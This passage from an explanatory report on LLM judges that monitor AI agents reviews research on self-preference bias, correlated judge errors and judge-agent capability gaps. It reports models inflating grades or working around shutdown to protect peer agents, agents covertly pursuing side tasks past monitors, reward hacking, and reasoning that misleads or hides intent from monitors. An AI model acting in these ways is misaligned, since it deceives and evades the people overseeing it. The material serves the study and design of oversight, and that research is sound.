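- Computer use. Models rated actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
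- Confidential email. A model working under pressure at a simulated company could send secret documents to outsiders, and then had to rate the risk of what it had done.

The researchers also ran simpler tests with essays and multiple-choice questions. Every model showed the bias somewhere, although not on every task.

The most precise result comes from code correctness, where tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the scores separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

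When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means it put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, respectively. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in these formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. On this task, moving GPT-5's review to a new conversation worked as well as using another developer's model.

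The AUROC fell because the scores rose mainly for broken patches. Moving the threshold can correct for poor calibration, but it cannot fully restore a judge's ability to distinguish good patches from bad ones.

In one of the code-risk settings, the judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented the planted instructions when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

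Telling the judge who wrote the code did not by itself produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's turn and varied the stated author, naming either the judge or another model. Each judge's average scores usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the patch was in the judge's own turn and the judge had actually written it. When the patch in that turn came from another model, the shift was usually much smaller or absent, although some shifts appeared in the computer-use scenarios, where none of the actions were the judge's own. Where the patch appears in the conversation therefore explains only part of the effect, and the judge must also be responding to something in its own work.

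Stated authorship may still matter on other tasks. It changed GPT-4's choices in one of the two news collections, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that such labels can raise or lower scores. A monitor can leave out the agent's name unless the rubric needs it.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating code for harm did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers do not know what causes it, though they compare it to people's habit of defending choices they have already made.

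Their tasks were short and simple, and they did not test sessions with hundreds of tool calls. Most of the models were from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Still, Tsui and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar pattern, in which models correct an error from an outside source but not the same error in their own output.

### Giving the judge a new conversation

Builders of monitors should therefore avoid asking the agent to judge itself in a follow-up question such as "How risky was that?" This approach is tempting mainly because it is cheap. The model provider has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored results, while a separate judge has to process the transcript again.

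A safer monitor copies the user's request, the relevant part of the transcript and the exact command into a new conversation. It puts all of this in the user's turn, as material to assess, and asks for a score against the rubric. In the force-push example, the judge would then see the command as someone else's proposal, even if the same model had made it minutes earlier. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid this way.

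A customer who brings a judge should check how the monitor formats the transcript for it. Some software might replay the agent's messages as assistant turns and then ask for a score. This may do little harm when the judge comes from another developer. If the customer then replaced that judge with the agent's own model, the same format could make the judge more lenient, and tests on stored examples from other models would probably miss the problem.

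A new conversation does not give the judge new knowledge. If the agent thinks that "clean up old branches" includes a colleague's unfinished work, a second copy of the same model may well read the request the same way. Two different models can also make the same mistake. Whether their errors are correlated is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

It also doesn't stop the judge from trusting the agent's account of events. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges on recordings of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The main fault, shared by models from every developer, was accepting unfinished tasks as finished. These models relied more on what the agent wrote than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model, was stricter but rejected more runs that had succeeded.

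This kind of leniency does not depend on who wrote the text. It matters most in trailing review, where a judge may have to decide whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run. *OSReward* suggests explicitly instructing the judge to verify completion, but leaves testing this to later work. Switching to another developer's model is unlikely to be enough, because the fault appeared in every model family.

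### Peer preservation

A judge might also protect other AI systems, including those from other developers. Potter and colleagues (2026) called this peer preservation. Their experiments are easiest to follow through *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication.

In the scenarios closest to monitoring, a model had to assess another agent's work. The work was poor, and under the simulated company's rules, an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. The model also learned whether its past work with that agent had gone well, moderately well or badly. The researchers checked whether the model raised the grade above what the evidence supported. In other scenarios, the model could interfere with the shutdown directly.

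Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting peers and that the models learned about the relationship from documents they read during the task. The replication describes three versions of the set-up, including one in which the instructions also stated the relationship and another in which the model learned of it from a memory summary.

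The replication covered five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, the effect went in the same direction as in the original study. Models favoured the other agent in their assessments even after a bad working relationship, and did so more after a good one. The size of the effect was less consistent. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again. An older language model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether the grades were inflated, so the evidence about lenient AI judges depends partly on another AI judge. The replicators checked 50 of its scores by hand.

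The replicators' most useful addition was a comparison with people. They replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose the job after a low grade, and kept everything else the same. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty among AI systems is a poor explanation. A general reluctance to let a colleague suffer for a bad grade would fit better, although the experiment did not identify the cause.

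*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment in which four models faced decisions about shutting down themselves or a peer. Some worked around the shutdown, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused to do the task at all. In a monitor, such a refusal would count as a failure to grade.

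### What carries over to ordinary review

An ordinary monitor lacks most of the conditions that led models to protect their peers in these scenarios. The judge has no history with the agent, and its score can stop one command without shutting the agent down permanently. The peer-preservation experiments therefore do not show that a judge in Watcher or auto mode would give the force-push a lower score.

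*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that is closer to ordinary review. Three judge models labeled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers then added one sentence to the judges' instructions, saying either that low scores would lead to retraining of the model under review, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

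The judges became more lenient on the difficult cases. When shown subtly harmful answers to a standard set of dangerous requests, all three flagged fewer under every version of the sentence. The drops ranged from 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points, and the largest was for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which went from flagging 33.1% of these answers to 23.3%. For openly harmful answers, the changes were smaller, and the judges sometimes flagged more.

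Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes those where nothing changed. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges wrongly flagged fewer safe answers. The largest drop came with the promise of release, where one might expect a careful judge to become stricter. A wish to save the other model cannot easily explain that. Reading the judge's explanations would not have exposed the leniency, since a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

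There is also some evidence from real investigations. Some of METR's AI helpers took on the attackers' point of view in the Hugging Face investigation. They may have absorbed the attackers' reasoning by reading thousands of pages of it, which would be a risk for any judge that reads long transcripts. Nobody has reported that the helpers were trying to protect anyone.

A customer can control part of this leniency through the text it adds to the rubric. A company might tell its judge that an agent will be retired after three blocked actions, hoping to make the judge more careful. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that this sentence could make the judge miss more borderline cases, and the judge can score a command without it. A company that already has such a sentence in its rubric can test its effect by scoring the same difficult cases with and without it.

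## Why two different models can miss the same failures

A judge with no leniency can still let the force-push through if it misreads "clean up old branches" the same way the agent did. Customers who bring a judge from another developer usually hope it will read the request differently. Their protection depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

### How often both checkers miss

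Suppose two judges review every action, either can stop it, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same harmful action 1% of the time (10% × 10%). Real pairs of judges usually do worse, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. A command that deletes a production database looks dangerous to almost any judge, while a force-push that the user may or may not have asked for is hard for all of them to classify.

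To bring difficulty into the calculation, let θA(x) be the probability that judge A misses harmful case x, and θB(x) the same probability for judge B. The judges work separately, so the probability that both miss case x is θA(x) × θB(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all harmful cases, written E[θAθB]. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

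Cov(θA, θB) = E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB]

Rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The term E[θA]E[θB] is the 1% we get by multiplying the two judges' miss rates. The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both judges, and negative if each judge tends to do well on the cases the other misses. In all three rows of this table, each judge misses 10% of harmful actions overall.

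| Situation | Judge A misses | Judge B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases are equally hard | 10% of every kind | 10% of every kind | 1% |
| The same cases are hard for both | 2% of the easy 80%, 42% of the hard 20% | 2% of the easy 80%, 42% of the hard 20% | 3.56% |
| Each is strong where the other is weak | 2% of one half, 18% of the other | 18% of one half, 2% of the other | 0.36% |

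The middle row comes from 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.0356. Nearly all of these joint misses are hard cases. Once judge A has missed a case, judge B misses it 36% of the time instead of 10%, because a case that A missed is probably hard. Similarly, Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer of the auto mode judge's misses than they would have if their misses were independent of the judge's.

A less accurate model can therefore be the better second judge. If judge C misses 20% of harmful actions but its misses are unrelated to A's, A and C together miss 2%. That is less than A and B together miss in the middle row, even though B alone misses half as many as C.

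A second copy of the same model may add nothing. If a model always gives the same verdict on the same case, θ is either 0 or 1 for each case, and both copies miss the same 10%. Real models vary somewhat between runs, so a second run may catch a few more failures.

The formula applies only if either checker can stop the action. In Watcher, a failure gets through if either triage or the gateway misses it. If each judge misses 10% of failures, 19% get through when their errors are independent and 16.4% when the same cases are hard for both. Using two dissimilar models for triage and the gateway therefore doesn't improve recall by itself, and can slightly reduce it.

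The agent and the judge are the pair that benefits from being different. A well-meaning agent acts as a first check, because it proposes a harmful action only when it fails to see the harm. In the formula, θA(x) becomes the probability that the agent proposes a harmful action in situation x, and θB(x) becomes the probability that the judge then lets it through. If both models misread the same requests, harmful actions will get through more often than you would expect from the models' separate error rates.

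### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 uses a two-program variant that disconnects the automatic control of the wing flaps when the programs disagree. Engineers expected N-version programming to improve reliability because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

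In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

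Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because its ambiguities had been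 corrected during an earlier project.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Later experiments also found shared failures. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups of three were still worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee how a particular group will perform.

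The joint-failure formula comes from this period. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If both programs come from the same population of programmers, θA and θB are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. This variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so even programmers who never communicate will produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

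Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to be developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance in difficulty becomes a covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. In theory, two programs can then fail together less often than independent programs would, as in the last row of the table. Engineers tried to achieve this by requiring teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, as Airbus did for the A320's flight controls. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but treats identical patterns of difficulty as the worst case.

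Like Airbus, a customer who brings a judge from another developer is relying on separately built systems to fail in different ways. This works only if the two developers' methods produce models with different weaknesses.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. Five coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, worked from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages between them. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening.

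Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed on the million test inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 21 programs that did fail, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same coding tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools (55%).

Switching tools therefore helped modestly. The comparison provides little evidence about pairing a GPT model with a Claude model, because every Codex program that passed the screening was free of failures and so was left out.

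Most failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Tools from several companies made this mistake, perhaps because their models had learned it from similar material.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the gain over a typical program was smaller than the drop from 387 to 131. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

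Writing a program is a different task from reviewing an action, and this result comes from only one specification. But the rubric and the user's request are something like a specification for a judge. If the rubric doesn't explain how to score a push to a colleague's branch, two unrelated models may make the same wrong guess, and replacing the judge model would leave the rubric unchanged.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found that language models can miss the same failures as "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. One decision model, Jev, came with a warning that it may read negation and the scope of an instruction too literally. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even though the researchers had told them to pay attention to negation and scope. Possible causes include unstated conventions in the rubrics, similar training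 and a reluctance to award top scores, but the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Larger studies have compared models on multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

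These figures don't measure how often two models miss the same failure. A monitor that can only stop an action or let it run can miss a failure only by letting the action run, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. Kim and colleagues show that models often share the same misconception, which makes joint misses more likely, but they don't measure how common those misses are on dangerous commands.

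A shared developer explained only a small part of the overlap. After adjustment for accuracy, it added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers in the collection of 71 models. In the larger collection, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. When the researchers had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, the effect of a shared developer was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

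In the collection of 71 models, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points to its agreement with an average model, which was more than twice the effect of sharing a developer. A customer who switches from one leading developer's model to another's may therefore keep much of the overlap in missed failures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. CAPA removes that agreement and measures what remains:

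CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The parts of the formula are:

- c_obs is the observed agreement. For each answer option, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give it, then add the products for all the options and average the totals over the questions. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.
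- c_exp is the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy. It equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m, where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. With k options on a question, m is the average of 1/(k − 1), the chance that two wrong answers match.
- 1 − c_exp is the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Dividing by it puts a ceiling of 1 on the measure.

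A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would. A positive score means they agree more often, and a negative score means they agree less often.

For a judge with only two verdicts, k is 2, and the numerator simplifies to twice the covariance in the joint-failure formula. The two judges in the table each catch 90% of harmful actions, so c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their CAPA on those actions is 0 in the top row, 0.28 in the middle row and −0.07 in the bottom row. Even a score of 0.28 here means more than three times as many joint misses as independent judges would have.

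Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 open models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. An early check suggested that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its mistakes different.

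Wrong answer keys may explain part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining "errors". Neither study's main results rule this out. The same problem would affect monitor tests that use unreliable reference labels.

More recent evidence confirms that judge models share errors but does not suggest that they are interchangeable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. For two judges, the same formula gives about 1.7, so a second judge with a typical correlation still adds a good deal of information.

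### Why a judge overrates models like itself

Shared mistakes can look like favouritism. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as an agent, it will mark that answer correct even if it has no bias towards the agent's style or developer.

Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine open models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. The researchers separately measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

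Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

More accurate models might both resemble a good judge and deserve higher scores, so the researchers used partial correlation to measure the relationship between similarity to the judge and score after accounting for accuracy. The correlation was positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65, and tended to be higher for smaller judges. The relationship held across developers, so choosing a judge from outside the agent's model family would not remove it.

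This does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing this properly would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to do that.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it could not answer itself. In a monitor, overrating would lead to missed failures and underrating to false alarms. A judge's error rate with one agent may not hold for another. The researchers recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers.

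### Whether a reviewer from another family finds more

In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer based on this idea, called Rubber Duck, to Copilot CLI, its commercial coding agent for the command line. When a Claude model does the work, a GPT model reviews the plan, code or tests at certain points and returns a short list of concerns. Rubber Duck cannot block anything, so it is closer to a second opinion than to a monitor. In May, GitHub extended it so that a Claude model can review a GPT model's work, and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5 (GitHub, 2026).

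GitHub tested the original version on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, each working alone. The reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8% on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and by 4.8% on the hardest problems.

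The reviewer caught some serious mistakes. In one case, Sonnet had designed a job scheduler that would start and then exit without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently removed three of the four search categories from every query.

GitHub's test shows that GPT-5.4's reviews helped Sonnet, but not that they helped because GPT-5.4 comes from a different model family. GitHub did not report results for a Claude model reviewing Sonnet's work. Any second review gives the agent another chance to notice a mistake, and GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Sonnet. To isolate the effect of model family, GitHub would need to compare GPT-5.4 with a Claude reviewer of similar ability, using the same instructions and amount of computing.

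Khullar and colleagues' experiment with software patches comes closer to such a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed GPT-5's patches no better than GPT-5 did in a new conversation. But both scores were nearly perfect, which left almost no room for a difference, and the result may not hold for harder cases.

These results support choosing a judge from a different model family when two candidates are equally good, but not accepting a much weaker judge just because it is from a different family. In the earlier example, judge C beat the more accurate judge B only because C's errors were unrelated to A's. The multiple-choice studies suggest that such a judge is hard to find.

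### What a brand name can hide

Two models with different names may also share an origin. A company can take another developer's model, train it further on its own data and sell it under a new name. It can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may then pick up the other's mistakes even if the two share no weights. In either case, the two models are more alike than a customer would expect from their names.

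Kim and colleagues found a possible example when they compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X v3 from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. On about 22% of the questions, both models were wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those roughly 3,100 questions (99.87%). The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The average pair of models in the same collection matched on 60% of shared errors. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built by adding image input to a related text model, matched on 97%. The two supposedly unrelated models matched even more often than these known relatives. This is strong evidence of some connection, but it does not show whether the cause was a shared base model, distillation or something else.

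A customer can run the same kind of test without access to either model's weights. The customer puts several thousand difficult questions to both models and counts the wrong answers they share, then does the same with pairs known to be related and pairs that are probably unrelated. These other pairs are a better baseline than chance, because nearly every pair that Kim and colleagues tested agreed more often than chance predicts. Low agreement doesn't rule out a common origin, since later training can change many of a model's answers. Results from an API apply only to the model that the provider was serving at the time.

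Comparing two models' weights, where they are available, is a more direct test for a shared base model. Developers normally start training a new model from random numbers, so the weights of unrelated models should not match. Further training usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so models with the same base should still match closely, and a close match in many layers is unlikely to be a coincidence. The comparison has to account for developers disguising a shared base by reordering the units within a layer, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. It can also miss distillation, because a model trained on another's answers can start from different weights.

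To compare the internals of two models, the customer would need the weights of both, which it often cannot get. A bank that hosts an open model as its judge has the judge's weights, but if its agent runs on Claude or GPT, the bank cannot inspect the agent's weights. It can only compare how the two models behave, or ask both suppliers which base models and training data they used.

Even a correct family tree is only a rough guide to how often the judge will approve the agent's own harmful actions. Measuring that rate directly requires a large sample of failures. With the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode, two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss about half a case on average if their errors were independent, and about two cases if they shared weaknesses as in the middle row of the table. A customer could easily see one joint miss in either situation, and couldn't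 tell from that result whether the checkers' errors were independent.

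## How capable the judge must be compared with the model it watches

A judge from another model family can catch an agent's mistakes only if it understands what the agent is doing. The force-push is an easy case, since almost any language model's training data includes warnings about `git push --force`. A harder case is an agent proposing a 200-line script to reorganise a customer database, where one line deletes a column that the billing software still reads. A small judge may score the script 2 because it is tidy and fits the request. To score it correctly, the judge has to work out what that line does and which other programs need the column, which is close to the work the agent was doing.

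A customer who installs the strongest judge available will often be using the agent's own model or a closely related one, and even another developer's best model may share many of the agent's mistakes. Stronger models also usually cost more per check.

Besides costing less, a judge too weak to plan against its user is easier to trust. If an advanced agent might deliberately work against its user, an equally advanced judge might too, by choosing not to report what it sees. However, most failures so far look like mistakes, and spotting mistakes takes skill. Diario TI (2026), a technology news site, reports that Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million coding-agent tasks. According to the company, most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal.

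### METR's grid of judges and agents

The judge need not match the agent in everything, because checking work is often easier than doing it. SHUSHCAST, a prototype evaluation METR published in January 2026, gives some idea of how much weaker than the agent a judge can be. METR gave each agent a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and told it to complete an unrelated side task without alerting the monitor. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The judge was told only the main task, read the transcript, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. Many models served in both roles, so the results form a grid of judges against agents.

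METR measured each model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Judges with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons got more of them past the judges. When the judge could not see the agent's private reasoning, the number of uncaught side tasks also rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the judge's.

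If the same holds for ordinary monitoring, a judge can become less effective without changing. Each time a company upgrades its agent but keeps the same judge, the capability gap between them widens, and the recall the company measured when it approved the judge no longer applies.

METR's main measure combines the agent's skill with the judge's. If the agent completes the side task in a share s of its runs, and the judge flags a share c of those, then:

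share uncaught = s × (1 − c)

If an agent cannot do the side task, its uncaught share is low whichever model judges it. To isolate c, METR therefore also looked at only the runs in which the agent succeeded. According to a correction METR published in July, c averaged 52% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting with its reasoning hidden. That average includes judges as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the best judges did better.

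METR set a separate threshold for each pair so that the judge flagged 5% of harmless runs. This was to stop a judge from scoring well by flagging everything. At that rate, a company would get 50 false alarms in every 1,000 harmless sessions. A customer who installs a new judge but keeps the old threshold may get quite a different false alarm rate.

The weakest judges sometimes missed the side task. Others detected it but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, detected that an agent had run a tool that searches for security holes but judged that this could be part of the main task. Anthropic found a similar weakness in auto mode, where the judge usually identified the danger and then treated it as acceptable. A more capable judge therefore has to be better at judging how suspicious an action is, as well as at reading code.

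The trend across the grid is more reliable than any single cell, because each threshold came from about six innocent runs and the margin of uncertainty for the worst pairs was around 50 percentage points wide. Few of the agents made a skilled attempt to hide the side task, so the judges might do worse against agents that did.

### Whether debate can rescue a weaker judge

*No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests whether a better procedure can make up for a weaker judge. It compares five models, five strategies and two types of task. In direct monitoring, the judge scores the record. Other strategies include interrogation and debate. In a "blind" debate, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments, not the record.

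GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUC (also called AUROC) from blind debate. AUC cannot exceed 1, so GPT-4o must have started at 0.69 or lower, which means it put at least 31 in 100 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model named in the abstract, gained less with every strategy.

A judge in the middle of the range thus had the most to gain. GPT-5 needed little help, and GPT-4o-mini was less able to use it. Five models are too few to show where that middle range begins and ends, and all three named here are now old, so the result doesn't establish how well today's small models would judge. It does suggest that an elaborate procedure does little to make up for a judge's lack of basic ability.

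The paper's third finding is that giving a judge more context can worsen its results. In the paper's reward-hacking tasks, an agent could earn credit without doing the work, for example by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. The agent's reasoning could mislead the judges in these tasks. Blind debate, whose judges saw the least, gave the best results averaged over all five models. The debaters still have to read the record, and the debate adds several model calls, so blind debate suits trailing review better than a check that a developer is waiting for.

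### Narrower questions, and the right amount of context

METR's judges had to look for any sign that the agent was pursuing another task. A customer can ask a narrower question, such as "Does this script delete data that the user did not mention?" A small judge can answer it by comparing what the script deletes with what the user mentioned, without evaluating the rest of the design.

Asking the judge narrow questions stops helping when no question covers the failure, or when the narrow question is as hard as the broad one. For example, a judge that has never seen the billing software cannot answer the narrow question "Does any other program read this column?"

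More context helps the judge when the verdict depends on a fact from elsewhere in the session, such as the developer's permission to overwrite a branch, or when the failure is spread over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole sessions after a model trained for long tasks showed failures that earlier evaluations had missed.

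A weak judge may be unable to use the extra material. GPT-4o missed a mathematics problem that an agent solved halfway through a long machine-learning task. Some transcripts did not fit into the judges' context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), including 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% of those given to DeepSeek R1. METR counted each such failure as a probability of zero. If a company's monitoring software did the same, it would approve the longest sessions without reviewing them.

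*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that, in three test environments where agents attempted sabotage, judges often did better with less information. The paper proposes having one model pick out the relevant passages and another score them, and tests this with a small judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The second model cannot score a passage that the first leaves out, so a customer who builds such a monitor should test the selection separately, for example by checking whether a line that deletes a column reaches the scoring model.

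### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out private reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may reveal the purpose of an action to a judge when the code alone does not. In METR's experiment, access to this reasoning raised the average catch rate against GPT-5 from 52% to 80%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning but the full text of GPT-5's.

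These figures may be higher than a customer can expect. METR got GPT-5's reasoning through a collaboration with OpenAI, whereas a customer may receive only a summary or nothing. OpenAI also asked METR to show that reasoning only to OpenAI models, so the 52% and the 80% may not come from the same set of judges.

In a real incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, however, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, according to a METR finding reported by Diario TI. Reasoning that justified the actions may have persuaded the monitor.

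The two results are compatible. METR's agents had a secret instruction and often mentioned it in their reasoning, where a judge could read it. An agent that has mistakenly concluded that an action is proper will instead give reasons for taking it. The agent in the force-push example might write that the user asked for a clean history and that overwriting the branch is the normal way to get one. A weak judge that doesn't assess the action independently is likely to accept this explanation, and well-meaning agents do make this kind of mistake.

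A customer could have the judge score difficult cases twice, with and without the reasoning, and act on the higher score. That doubles the cost of those checks and will cause some extra false alarms, so it needs a trial on the customer's own cases first. The benefit may also shrink over time. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained control over what their reasoning reveals. A weak judge that relies on that reasoning would then lose its main source of help.

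### More time to think

The judge can also reason at length before it gives a score. This should help when it has the knowledge but needs several steps to apply it, for example to follow a variable through a long script. Longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact about the billing software, and it does not always correct poor judgement. In one of METR's runs, GPT-5 failed on both its medium and high reasoning settings to flag behaviour that METR thought a person would probably find suspicious. On the high setting it gave a probability of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12.

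Extra thinking is more practical in trailing review, or for the few actions that a faster judge has already found doubtful.

### When a better judge seems to raise more false alarms

A capable judge can also look worse than a weak one if the test's answer key is wrong, as an informal experiment posted on an online forum shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 20 programming tasks, some designed to produce bad behaviour, and a range of mostly open models judged the records. The counts below assume eight bad runs and twelve clean ones, which fits the published percentages.

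| Judge | Bad runs caught (of 8) | Clean runs flagged (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 0 |
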